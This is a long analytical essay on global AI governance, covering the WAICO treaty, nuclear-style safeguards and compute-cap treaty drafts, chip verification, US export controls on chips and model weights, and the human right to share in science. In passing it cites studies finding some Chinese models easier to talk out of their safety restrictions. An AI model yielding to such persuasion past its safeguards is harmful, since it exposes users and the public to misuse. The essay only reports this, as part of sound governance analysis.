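On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that will promote cooperation and governance for the benefit of all humanity. Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa were among the first signatories. None of the original 29 belongs to the G7 or the European Union, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. Iran and Vietnam signed later. By November the agreement had 38 signatories, according to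 EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

The agreement is a treaty, so it can bind its members. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, goes through it article by article. Article 2 sets out four purposes, which include wider access to AI technologies and services. Article 3 limits the organisation to civilian AI and lists its functions:

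- matching members that need something with members that can supply it;
- helping members build up their AI capacity;
- aligning strategies, rules and technical standards, and sharing best practices;
- strengthening scientific cooperation and encouraging an open-source ecosystem;
- promoting global governance of AI, in step with the UN's own process;
- working with other international organisations.

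These are tasks for the organisation, and Magliveras describes no obligation on members to hand over weights, provide computing power or disclose safety research. A member that contributed no knowledge might disappoint the others, but they would have difficulty identifying an article it had breached. For example, China could keep Alibaba's best model secret and remain a member in good standing.

Members' clearest obligation is to pay annual contributions, on a scale based on the one that the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services, uses for its budget. The scale can take account of a country's level of development. The organisation may also accept money from companies and individuals if its Council approves and the gift does not distort its purposes. A member can leave on a year's notice but must still pay what it owes.

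The Council might be able to create a duty to share later. It decides by consensus or, if that fails, by two-thirds of the members present and voting, with two-thirds of the membership as a quorum. If all 38 signatories joined, the quorum would be 26, and 18 votes could carry a decision at a meeting of that size if nobody abstained. Magliveras thinks the organisation could produce binding rules without a new treaty. But the functions in Article 3 concern building consensus and encouraging cooperation, so a member ordered to surrender a model would have a good argument that the Council had exceeded its powers, and it could also leave the organisation.

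The agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect. China approved it first, in November 2026, and Вести.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* reports that the Russian government accepted it later that month. Клерк.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as the date of both the agreement's entry into force and the Russian decree, so it may conflate the two. With only three members, two could decide for the whole organisation.

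So far, the sharing consists of offers and requests. Xi announced 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars for developing countries, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that an Iranian official called for affordable access to computing power and models for all countries at the organisation's first summit, in Beijing. His request suggests that the agreement does not already guarantee such access.

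### Supporters and critics of the organisation

Supporters of WAICO stress representation. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, as saying at the opening of the Shanghai conference that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" cannot govern AI. Any state may apply to join. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. Critics reply that one government proposed and hosts WAICO. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 writes in the CEIAS collection that it belongs to a set of parallel institutions through which China promotes state control of information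 over human rights.

Access is probably the main attraction for members. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, thinks China may look like the steadier partner because US policy on foreign access to models has changed quickly. She also doubts how much is new, because the organisation seems to her mostly a grouping of projects that China already runs with individual countries. A country may still gain from a training course even if China could have arranged it without the organisation, but it can't count on the course being repeated.

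Both sides expect the organisation to spread technical standards, but disagree about whether this is good. Common standards would let a small country use tools from several suppliers and spare it the work of writing its own rules. SESEC asks whether the result will be real pluralism or the adoption of Chinese standards, given that most members have limited technical capabilities. Blablová expects norms to spread more through Chinese models and infrastructure than through documents. If so, a member could end up following Chinese practice without having voted for it.

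The safety case is similarly mixed. Blablová mentions studies which found that some leading Chinese models are easier to talk out of their safety restrictions than comparable Western ones. Wider use would spread this weakness. She adds that the organisation could help by encouraging stricter tests. It would be most useful for weakest-link problems among its members, where training and shared tests could help countries with no specialist regulator. It can do much less about developers in the United States. An earlier proposal on Völkerrechtsblog was for a treaty body with the authority to harmonise safety standards and monitor AI. The organisation's functions in Article 3 include aligning standards but not monitoring.

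### What the category would require for each asset

Since the term itself requires nothing, the duties have to come from a treaty or fund that governments design to supply the good. A fairly ambitious one might have these terms:

| Asset | Who holds title? | Who may use it? | What duties follow? | Who receives a share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer, unless the fund buys the rights | Anyone, once the developer publishes them | Parties must pay for models that are safe to publish | Anyone with the computing power to run them |
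| Training compute | The owner, as before | The owner, its tenants and projects that the fund pays for | Parties must pay for the machine time that public projects need | The projects that the fund selects |
| Safety knowledge | The holder while it is secret; nobody once it is published, apart from copyright in the text | Everyone, apart from dangerous material | Parties must contribute money or findings, publish results and meet minimum standards | All states and laboratories |

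The category of global public goods fits safety knowledge best, because a published method can protect every country at little extra cost. It fits model weights only if someone pays the developer to publish them or the developer has its own reasons to do so. Both payment and publication are hardest to arrange for the newest models. The category doesn't fit compute, which remains a private good even if a declaration calls it a public one. Published weights therefore don't benefit everyone equally. A hospital in Malawi can download a free model for reading scans, but it still needs the machines and electricity to run it.

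## Frontier AI as a dual-use technology under safeguards

A dual-use technology has civilian uses and military or harmful ones. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and a frontier model that helps a hospital find flaws in its software can help an attacker find them too. Since 1970, governments have let countries buy nuclear reactors and fuel in exchange for letting inspectors account for their nuclear material. A similar exchange for AI could bring chips to countries that lack them, which declaring AI a public good cannot do.

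### The nuclear bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China), which had all tested a weapon before 1967. Three articles set out what the other parties give and get:

- Under Article II, they promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons.
- Under Article III, they accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, and no party may export such material or the equipment for processing it to them unless safeguards cover the material.
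- Under Article IV, every party has an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and parties that can help others to develop it must cooperate in doing so, with consideration for developing countries.

Each non-nuclear-weapon state signs a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The state declares its material and keeps accounts, and inspectors check the accounts against their own measurements. If a plant holds $I_0$ at the start of a period, receives $R$, ships out $S$ and holds $I_1$ at the end, the material unaccounted for is

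$$M = (I_0 + R - S) - I_1.$$

A plant that starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships out 15 kg should have 105 kg left. If inspectors find 97 kg, 8 kg is missing, which is the amount at which the IAEA no longer rules out that someone could make a bomb.

Accounts cover only what a state declares. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq, a party to the treaty, had a secret enrichment programme. The IAEA later drew up an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access in the states that accept it.

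A country that complies and does without its own enrichment plant depends on foreign suppliers, who might cut it off for political reasons. The IAEA therefore keeps a fuel bank in Kazakhstan with about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly one full load for a large reactor. A member state may buy this uranium at the market price if exceptional circumstances have interrupted its supply, it cannot buy elsewhere, and it has a clean safeguards record.

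### Title and use in the Euratom Treaty

The Euratom Treaty of 1957, which now covers the whole European Union, separates owning nuclear material from using it. Article 86 makes special fissile material, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, the property of the Community. Article 87 gives whoever lawfully possesses the material an unlimited right to use and consume it, subject to safeguards and the treaty's other duties. Under Article 89, the holder keeps any gain and bears any loss in the material's value. A power company in Spain can therefore buy enriched uranium, use it in a reactor and sell the electricity, while the Community owns the fuel.

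Euratom's legal ownership of fissile material mainly supports its control over that material. The European Commission can withdraw material from an operator that breaks the safeguards rules, and a supply agency has the first option on material that European companies produce. Ownership under Article 86 of the Euratom Treaty covers only material under safeguards, so it excludes the plutonium in French warheads.

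An AI treaty could divide rights in model weights in the same way. An international authority would hold title to the most capable models, while developers kept the right to run them and the profits. If a developer broke the safety rules, the authority could recall its model. This would take much less from developers than common heritage status. But a recall would be harder to enforce for a model than for uranium, because the Commission can have fuel rods removed, whereas an AI authority would have to verify that the developer had deleted every copy of the weights.

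### Belfield's four institutions

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the Cambridge researcher Belfield (2024) proposes four institutions that would apply much of the nuclear bargain to AI. All four rely on compute, because frontier training needs large, expensive sites and chips that very few companies can make. He notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

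The institution closest to existing law is national regulation of large training runs. A developer would notify its government before any run above $10^{26}$ operations. Over time, it would also have to submit a risk assessment, obtain approval, let auditors into its data centres and pass independent tests before release. A regulator can tell in advance whether a run will cross the line, because the number of operations is roughly

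$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the values that make up the weights) and $D$ is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations, or 38% of the threshold. Belfield took the $10^{26}$ figure partly from a US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, but California's law on frontier developers uses the same number.

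An International AI Agency would harmonise these national rules and monitor compliance. It would also promote the technology, for instance by helping members build skills and computing infrastructure. The IAEA likewise has a statutory objective to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity.

A Secure Chips Agreement would back up the agency by having its parties refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. This is stricter than Article III of the nuclear treaty, which requires safeguards on the exported material but does not require the whole country to be certified. Belfield expects the threat to work because chips go out of date within a few years, so a country cannot stockpile enough to ignore the agreement for long.

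Finally, the United States, its allies and the leading companies would train frontier models together. Belfield compares this partnership to the programme that builds the F-35 fighter and, in passing, to Intelsat, the satellite venture. Users in member countries could query a model over the internet, or the partnership could send the weights to licensed companies and agencies, much as an enrichment plant sends fuel to power stations under the IAEA's supervision. The United States would probably make the final decisions. Eventually the partnership might get first access to the newest chips, while everyone else would buy the previous generation.

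### How inspectors would check chips

Belfield would start with a register of advanced chips, each with its own identity number. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to begin. Inspectors could then visit data centres and check a random sample. If an operator has tampered with a fraction $f$ of its chips, the chance that a sample of $n$ includes at least one of them is

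$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

If 1% of the chips have been altered, checking a sample of 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, even in a data centre with 100,000 chips. Sampling also limits how much of a company's work inspectors see. That matters politically, because the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for fear of losing trade secrets.

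A trusted server could also verify roughly where a chip is by sending it a cryptographic challenge and timing the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within $t$ seconds is at most $ct/2$ away, where $c$ is the speed of light. An answer within two milliseconds puts the chip within 300 kilometres. A chip smuggled to China would take over 50 milliseconds longer to answer a European server than a chip in Europe would. Belfield writes that the difference would be a few microseconds, so the method is more practical than he suggests.

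An agency could learn little from these techniques about countries that stay outside it. Belfield thinks an agency made up of US allies is more likely than one that includes China, partly because of American fears of espionage. Such an agency could assure Japan that a British laboratory was following the rules, but it could not inspect the laboratories that most worry the US government.

### Treaties that would cap training compute

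Belfield wants to make frontier training safer, while others would stop it by treaty until researchers know how to control the results. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a draft treaty that would ban AI systems trained with more than $10^{24}$ operations and require regulation of those above $10^{21}$. States would self-report their large concentrations of advanced hardware. The draft leaves inspections and the international agency to later negotiations, and it commits the parties only to collaborate in good faith on distributing benefits globally.

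Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose the same cap of $10^{24}$ operations, with prior approval and monitoring for runs above $10^{22}$. Nobody could lawfully repeat the training run for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and which took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations by Belfield's figures. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that AI much more intelligent than people would probably kill everyone. Under their proposal, the United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could check the other through its own intelligence services as well as through inspectors. They admit that neither government now has the political will for this.

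The most detailed text is If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of a 2025 book that makes the same argument about extinction. Its main rules on verification are:

- Each party must move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into declared facilities within 120 days and update its register every 90 days.
- Before a run between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ operations, the party must give a new International Superintelligence Agency the training code and supervised access to the data. The agency has 30 days to respond, which it can extend, and silence counts as approval.
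- The agency verifies the use of chips continuously, with inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and reruns of declared work.
- If a majority of the agency's 15-member council approves a surprise inspection of a suspected site, the host must open it within 24 hours. A country faces at most 20 of these a year unless the council changes the limit.

The cluster limit follows from the cap. Sixteen H100s perform at most about $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic that the draft uses as its measure. To reach the cap they would need

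$$\frac{10^{24}}{1.6 \times 10^{16}} \approx 6.3 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds},$$

or two years at full speed. A small undeclared cluster could therefore reach the banned range only very slowly, although it could reach the $10^{22}$ line for monitoring in about a week.

The draft also authorises parties, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb facilities in any country that seems to be developing superintelligence, whether or not that country has joined. The nuclear treaty contains nothing comparable.

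| Scheme | What do states declare? | Who inspects? | What does a compliant state receive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | All nuclear material in peaceful use | The IAEA | Nuclear trade and cooperation |
| Belfield | Large training runs, data centres and advanced chips | National regulators, later an international agency | Permission to import advanced chips; frontier models for members of the partnership |
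| Miotti | Large concentrations of advanced hardware | An agency that states have yet to negotiate | An unspecified share of the benefits |
| Scher and colleagues | Chip clusters and training runs above $10^{22}$ operations | Coalition inspectors, with US and Chinese intelligence | Possibly security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses |
| If Anyone Builds It | Clusters above 16 H100s and training runs above $10^{22}$ operations | The International Superintelligence Agency | A presumption that it may buy chips, but no right to other parties' models |

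### Export controls as the national version

The United States already applies a version of this category unilaterally. Its Commerce Department requires licences for many exports of advanced chips and sets the conditions itself, without a treaty or an international inspector.

In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the system from chips to models. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a new control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models" in the official abstract of what became known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) explains that exporters would need a licence to send such weights to any country if training had used at least $10^{26}$ operations, and that the bureau would by default refuse licences for countries outside a list of allies. Published weights were exempt, as were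 closed models trained with less compute than the largest published model. The bureau believed that no model yet met the criteria.

The rule also covered models that foreign companies trained abroad on chips subject to US export controls. A Chinese developer would have needed an American licence to pass its own model to another company in China, as Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025) points out.

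For chips, the rule came close to a nuclear-style bargain. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* describes three groups of countries: eighteen close allies that faced few restrictions, a banned group that could buy nothing, and a middle group. In the middle group, unverified buyers could import 50,000 chips per country, or 100,000 if their government reached an agreement with the United States. Companies that met strict security requirements could obtain many more. The administration said this would open access to responsible foreign buyers, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*, but a trade association warned that it would discourage other countries from using American technology.

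The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the rescission removed the control on weights.

In June 2026, the United States briefly imposed an order that might look like a return of the control. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, reported that the Commerce Department had issued it against two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using the models, so Anthropic switched both off for every customer. A US official confirmed the order, which National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude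 Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reported that the department had lifted it by 1 July.

The order restricted who could use two named models and created no general rule on weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's main rule on chip exports from earlier in the year, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), concerns semiconductors. At the end of 2026 the United States therefore had no dedicated export control on model weights. General controls, such as those on embargoed countries and on support for weapons programmes, still applied, and the department could issue another order like the one to Anthropic.

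Controls on chips became stricter in the same November rule that removed the control on weights. Before it, exporters needed licences for about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It also covers chips for a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 counts as 15,840 units, so the limit is

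$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}840} \approx 758$$

A supplier cannot avoid the export rule for advanced AI chips by asking no questions. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), if a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use.

The rule may face a legal challenge. The bureau used to advise that its export regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service, and it supported a bill to change this (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). This history suggests that the bureau doubted its own authority.

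Exporters can still ship chips to China under licence. In January 2026 the bureau moved certain chip models to case-by-case review. One licence condition in the Federal Register limits an exporter's shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the quantity it ships to customers in the United States.

The United States has also considered asking more of chip buyers. Tom's Hardware describes proposals under which buyers of medium-sized clusters might have to accept inspections by US officials, and anyone building a cluster of 200,000 or more Nvidia GB300 chips would have to invest in American AI infrastructure. The United Arab Emirates already had to match each dollar it spent on its AI facilities with a dollar invested in the United States. Under Article IV of the nuclear treaty, countries with the technology are supposed to help developing ones, but these terms would have buyers finance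 the supplier's industry.

National control also exposes buyers to sudden decisions. Anthropic says the letter containing the June order gave no specific details of the security concern. A foreign hospital that relied on Fable 5 would have lost it for more than two weeks. The IAEA created its fuel bank to protect electricity companies from this sort of interruption, but AI has no equivalent.

### Counting chips and copying weights

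Nuclear accounting would work well for chips. If a data centre starts with 100,000 chips, receives 20,000 and ships out 5,000, it should have 115,000. A count of 114,600 would leave 400 missing, 25 times the limit for an undeclared cluster in the draft treaty. Chips are also easier to count than plutonium, some of which sticks to pipes and filters. Finding the chips that companies already own is harder. Scher and colleagues think it would take customs records, electricity data, informers and intelligence services, because some owners would never declare them.

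The same accounting is useless for model weights because a thief can copy them without removing the original file, so the accounts still balance, whereas stealing plutonium reduces the measured stock. Belfield's comparison between weights and reactor fuel fails for a related reason. A power station uses up its fuel and needs more, so a supplier can punish a violation by stopping deliveries. A licensed company that breaks its agreement can keep running the model it has, and the supplier can withhold only the next model and the next generation of chips.

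Anyone can already download some models above the cap, and inspectors cannot recall the copies. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about $5 \times 10^{24}$.

Progress in training methods would also weaken any fixed threshold. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. If a capability needs $C_0$ operations today, then after $t$ years it needs

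$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{3^t}.$$

A capability that takes $10^{24}$ operations today would take $10^{22}$ after $\ln 100/\ln 3 \approx 4.2$ years. A developer could then train a model as capable as the banned ones in about a week on 16 chips, without telling anyone. Lowering the thresholds every year, as Miotti's draft expects, would delay this, but inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers.

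The later proposals therefore also restrict research. The restriction in the If Anyone Builds It draft covers any improvement to training methods that makes frontier models more capable or cheaper to develop. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work, so governments could keep track of them through interviews and whistleblowers. But the restriction would also cover safety research that raises capability, and it would be much harder to verify than a chip count because a researcher can work out a better algorithm on paper.

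Compute safeguards would thus be most useful for a limited time and against the largest projects. They could give governments several years of warning and control over new frontier training. They could do little about a model that someone had already trained and copied, for which governments would have to rely on security, on controls over who may use it and on defences against misuse. (Developers already restrict access to some models that are especially good at finding software flaws.)

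### Would a treaty freeze the leaders' advantage?

Many countries have long complained that the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep their nuclear weapons and forbids everyone else to acquire them. A cap on training compute could create a similar division. American and Chinese companies would keep the models they had trained before the cap took effect, and no other country could lawfully train equally capable ones.

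Belfield recognises this objection to his chip agreement and says the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent it. He replies that export controls already exclude some countries, while his agreement would at least show them how to qualify for chips. It is fairer than the nuclear treaty in one respect, because any country could in principle pass the agency's tests, whereas the treaty's 1967 cut-off prevents any more countries from becoming recognised nuclear-weapon states. The partnership is harder to defend on this ground, since its members are US allies and it expressly aims to stay ahead of everyone else.

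Scher and colleagues can defend a cap by answering that the leaders would have to stop too. They list the loss of the US technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. The United States would give up the chance to extend its lead, but it would keep its existing models, and a ban on research would make those models harder to match. Giving other countries access to AI is therefore the more important part of the answer. Scher and colleagues suggest offering them security and AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The If Anyone Builds It draft presumes that parties may buy chips from one another and provides for voluntary contributions to training and beneficial uses of safe AI. However, it gives no party access to a model that another has trained unless the owner agrees.

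That is a poor bargain for a country without a frontier developer. Kenya, for example, would give up the right to train a large model in return for permission to buy chips it may not be able to afford. A fairer treaty would need its own Article IV, with a duty to let compliant countries use existing models for civilian purposes at a price near cost. It could also include an equivalent of the fuel bank. Stored chips would lose their value much faster than stored uranium, so the reserve would have to consist of contracts for computing time on current machines, spread across several countries so that no single government could cut it off.

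Inspections would fall on different countries than under the nuclear treaty. The IAEA mainly inspects states without nuclear weapons, while the five nuclear-weapon states choose which facilities to open. AI inspectors would spend most of their time in the United States and China, where most frontier training takes place. Poorer countries would have little to inspect, so they would have little to bargain with except a promise not to host developers who want to escape the rules.

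### What safeguards require for each asset

| Asset | Who holds title? | Who may use it? | What duties follow? | Who receives a share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer, or an authority under a Euratom-style treaty | The developer and licensed users | Holders must secure the file, allow tests and stop forbidden uses | Compliant states, if the treaty includes a duty to give access |
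| Training compute | The owner, as before | The owner and its tenants, within limits on training | Owners must register chips, report large runs and admit inspectors | Compliant states, which may buy chips |
| Safety knowledge | The holder, as before | Regulators and inspectors, and others where publication is safe | Developers must report test results, inspectors must protect trade secrets, and researchers may have to avoid restricted work | States that take part in joint testing and standards |

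The dual-use category fits compute best, whereas common heritage and global public goods fit safety knowledge better. Treating frontier AI as dual-use can also hinder the spread of safety knowledge. A country that joined a compute-cap treaty would learn much about where the world's chips are, but its researchers might no longer be free to publish a method that makes models more reliable.

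## The human right to share in the benefits of science

Some draft AI treaties would require governments to ban research into better training methods. A government that did so would have to justify the ban under human rights law. The United Nations' *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966) obliges its parties to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". The same article gives everyone a right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress, and lawyers often call the two protections together the right to science. Individuals hold this right, primarily against their own governments, whereas treaties on the seabed and on nuclear material give claims mainly to states.

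### Article 27 and Article 15

The UN General Assembly proclaimed the right in 1948, in Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Everyone may "share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Latin American delegates championed the clause because they thought their economies could not develop without access to science, according to Gabriel and Kasirzadeh. The Declaration is not a treaty, so the binding version is Article 15 of the Covenant:

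- Paragraph 1 gives everyone the right to take part in cultural life, to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications, and to have the moral and material interests in their own scientific, literary or artistic work protected.
- Paragraph 2 requires states to take steps to conserve, develop and spread science.
- Paragraph 3 protects freedom of research.
- Paragraph 4 recognises the value of international scientific cooperation.

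The Covenant had 172 parties in early 2024, including China, the United Kingdom and France. Article 15 does not specify how large a benefit people may claim or who must supply it. The fullest answer is *General comment No. 25* (2020), in which the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, the body of independent experts that monitors the Covenant, interprets the article. The Committee counts technology among the applications of science and mentions artificial intelligence by name, so on its reading a frontier model falls within the right. But the comment is not binding, as Mazibrada, Plozza and Porsdam Mann point out in *Innovating in uncharted terrain*, so a national court could read Article 15 more narrowly.

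### What states must do at once, over time and abroad

Article 2 of the Covenant requires each state to use "the maximum of its available resources" to realise the rights progressively. A government could treat that as permission to wait. The committee therefore lists core obligations that states must meet first, and the most relevant ones for AI are to:

- remove laws and practices that unjustifiably limit access to scientific knowledge and its applications;
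- ensure access to applications that are critical to health and other economic and social rights;
- give priority in public research spending to health, food and other basic needs;
- cooperate in science without unjustified restrictions on the movement of people, goods and knowledge.

States must end discrimination in access to science immediately. A state that fails to meet a core obligation must show that it made every reasonable effort to do so, including seeking help from abroad.

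The obligation to cooperate could affect export controls. Japan and the Netherlands, for example, are parties to the Covenant. On the committee's reading, Article 4 requires their restrictions on selling chipmaking equipment to China to have a basis in law, promote "the general welfare in a democratic society" and be compatible with the nature of the right. The committee adds that a state must choose the least restrictive measure that works. The Dutch government could probably defend controls that keep chips out of weapons programmes, but would have more trouble defending controls meant to preserve a commercial lead.

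A ban on AI research would face a stricter test, because the committee puts a "strict burden of justification" on any limit to the content of research. The committee applies the precautionary principle more readily to the use of scientific results, so a cap on training runs would be easier to defend than a ban on papers about algorithms. However, a state could argue that a large training run is itself research.

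States may take time to fulfil their duties to widen access. Their steps must be deliberate and concrete, and the committee applies a strong presumption against moving backwards. If Kenya gave its universities free computing time and later wanted to cancel the programme, it would have to show that the cut was necessary and proportionate, and protect the people it hurt most.

The committee mostly uses "should" when it describes states' duties to people abroad. Developed states should fund science in developing countries, share its benefits with them, and regulate access to research results so that those countries can afford the products. The committee is firmer about companies, saying that a state has an obligation to regulate and monitor the multinational companies it can control, including when they act in other countries. States must also respect the Covenant when they vote in international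 organisations.

Rich countries dispute how much of this is law. When governments negotiated a complaints procedure for the Covenant in the 2000s, the United Kingdom, France and Canada were among those that called international assistance a moral obligation and denied that any state had a legal claim to it. Governments also disagree over what non-binding texts should include. In February 2026, the African Group complained that a UN resolution on social development no longer mentioned technology transfer (United Nations, *Social Development Commission Approves Several Resolutions Aimed at Ending Poverty*, 2026).

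China has used the language of human rights to call for wider access to AI. *China delivers joint statement on AI accessibility at UN Human Rights Council* (Zhang, 2026) reports that China spoke for 65 countries in July 2026 in favour of accessible AI "for diverse groups and all countries". The statement was largely about people with disabilities, older people and other vulnerable groups, and the report mentions no commitment of money or models. Other governments could still quote the statement when the committee next reviews China's record.

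### The creator's interest in the same article

A developer might answer that Article 15 also protects creators. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General Comment No. 17* (2006) rejects that argument for companies. Only human authors, alone or in groups, hold this right. It protects their personal link to their work and the income they need for an adequate standard of living, and a one-off payment can be enough to provide that income. An engineer at OpenAI could perhaps claim credit for her part in a model, but her salary probably satisfies the rest. OpenAI itself has to rely on ordinary property law and trade secrets. (European law is kinder to companies. The European Convention on Human Rights protects the possessions of companies as well as people, so Mistral could invoke it if France ordered it to hand over its weights.)

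Writers and illustrators whose work developers used for training have a better claim to protection under Article 15 than the developers do. The committee expects states to prevent the unauthorised use of works that modern technology makes easy to copy, for example by setting up collective licensing. Paying all these creators would make models more expensive, which could make it harder to give everyone affordable access under the same article.

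States have to balance authors' private interests against the public's interest in access, and the committee warns them not to favour authors unduly. States must prevent unreasonably high costs for essential medicines, seeds and schoolbooks from undermining the rights to health, food and education. Software is not on that list, so an advocate would have to argue that a diagnostic model is like a medicine. A state that lets others use a work in the public interest may also have to compensate its author.

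General Comment 25 suggests a less confrontational method, in which a government rewards a successful invention with a payment that does not depend on later sales. A health fund could pay a developer a fixed sum for a model that screens for tuberculosis, and clinics would then pay only the cost of running it.

### Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's human-rights argument

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh make a moral argument that does not depend on the Covenant. They start from a fairly short list of human rights that protect basic needs, such as food, health and education. If people cannot secure one of these rights without a technology, they have a claim to that technology, and if the claim is urgent, it can override the owner's right to exclude them. The clearest case is a drug during an epidemic. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that most uses of AI do not yet meet this condition.

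Given this concession, the argument might cover only particular inventions in emergencies, not advanced technology in general. They reply that strict necessity is too demanding a test, and that a technology can also support a claim when it is important for meeting a right or is the best feasible means of doing so. They cite mobile phones, which have improved incomes, schooling and public health in poor countries without some of the problems of aid. They add that the content of rights changes over time, so if AI makes better health and education attainable, people may become entitled to more of both. Narrow inventions would support a weaker claim than general-purpose technologies like electricity.

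The reply is reasonable, but "best feasible means" is an empirical claim that someone has to establish for each use. For example, a clinic with no nurse may gain more from hiring one than from using a model. Also, mobile phones spread mainly because companies found cheap ways to sell them, which is better evidence that access is valuable than that people have a right to it.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also ask who bears the duty, since human rights law traditionally addresses states. One philosophical view places the duty first on states and, if they fail, on whoever is most able to help, which may be a company that controls the technology. Another view places it directly on everyone, including companies, under which each may choose how to fulfil it but should do a fair share, and sometimes more if others do nothing. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that developers can bear responsibility on both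 views.

That is enough to criticise a developer that does nothing, but it rarely gives a particular country a claim against a particular company. A developer that offers free access to clinics in India could say it had done its share, even if clinics in Malawi got nothing.

The last difficulty Gabriel and Kasirzadeh discuss is that the claim ends once basic needs are met. They accept this and say that human rights give strong but conditional support to universal sharing. For a claim without an upper limit, they turn to other arguments, including the one about the global tree of knowledge. The limit has little practical effect for now, since one person in ten lives on less than about \$3 a day. Article 15 has no such limit, so a comfortable teacher in Portugal has the same right to enjoy scientific progress as a hungry child, although the article's core obligations focus on much the same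 basic needs as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh do.

### The United States and the companies

The United States signed the Covenant on 5 October 1977 but has never ratified it. The encyclopedia entry *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* calls ratification unlikely for the foreseeable future and notes that the United States has long been reluctant to recognise economic and social rights. Under the law of treaties, a state that has signed a treaty should not defeat its purpose while deciding whether to join, but it does not have to carry the treaty out. The United States, which has the most important AI laboratories, therefore has no duty under Article 15 to share anything.

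The Covenant does not bind companies either. The main international text that addresses them is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a soft-law instrument that the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the principles, states have a duty to protect people from abuses by companies, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, and victims should have access to a remedy. For a company, respect means avoiding harm, checking for it and putting it right. OpenAI should therefore find out whether its model gives patients dangerous advice, but its responsibility under the principles does not extend to lowering its prices.

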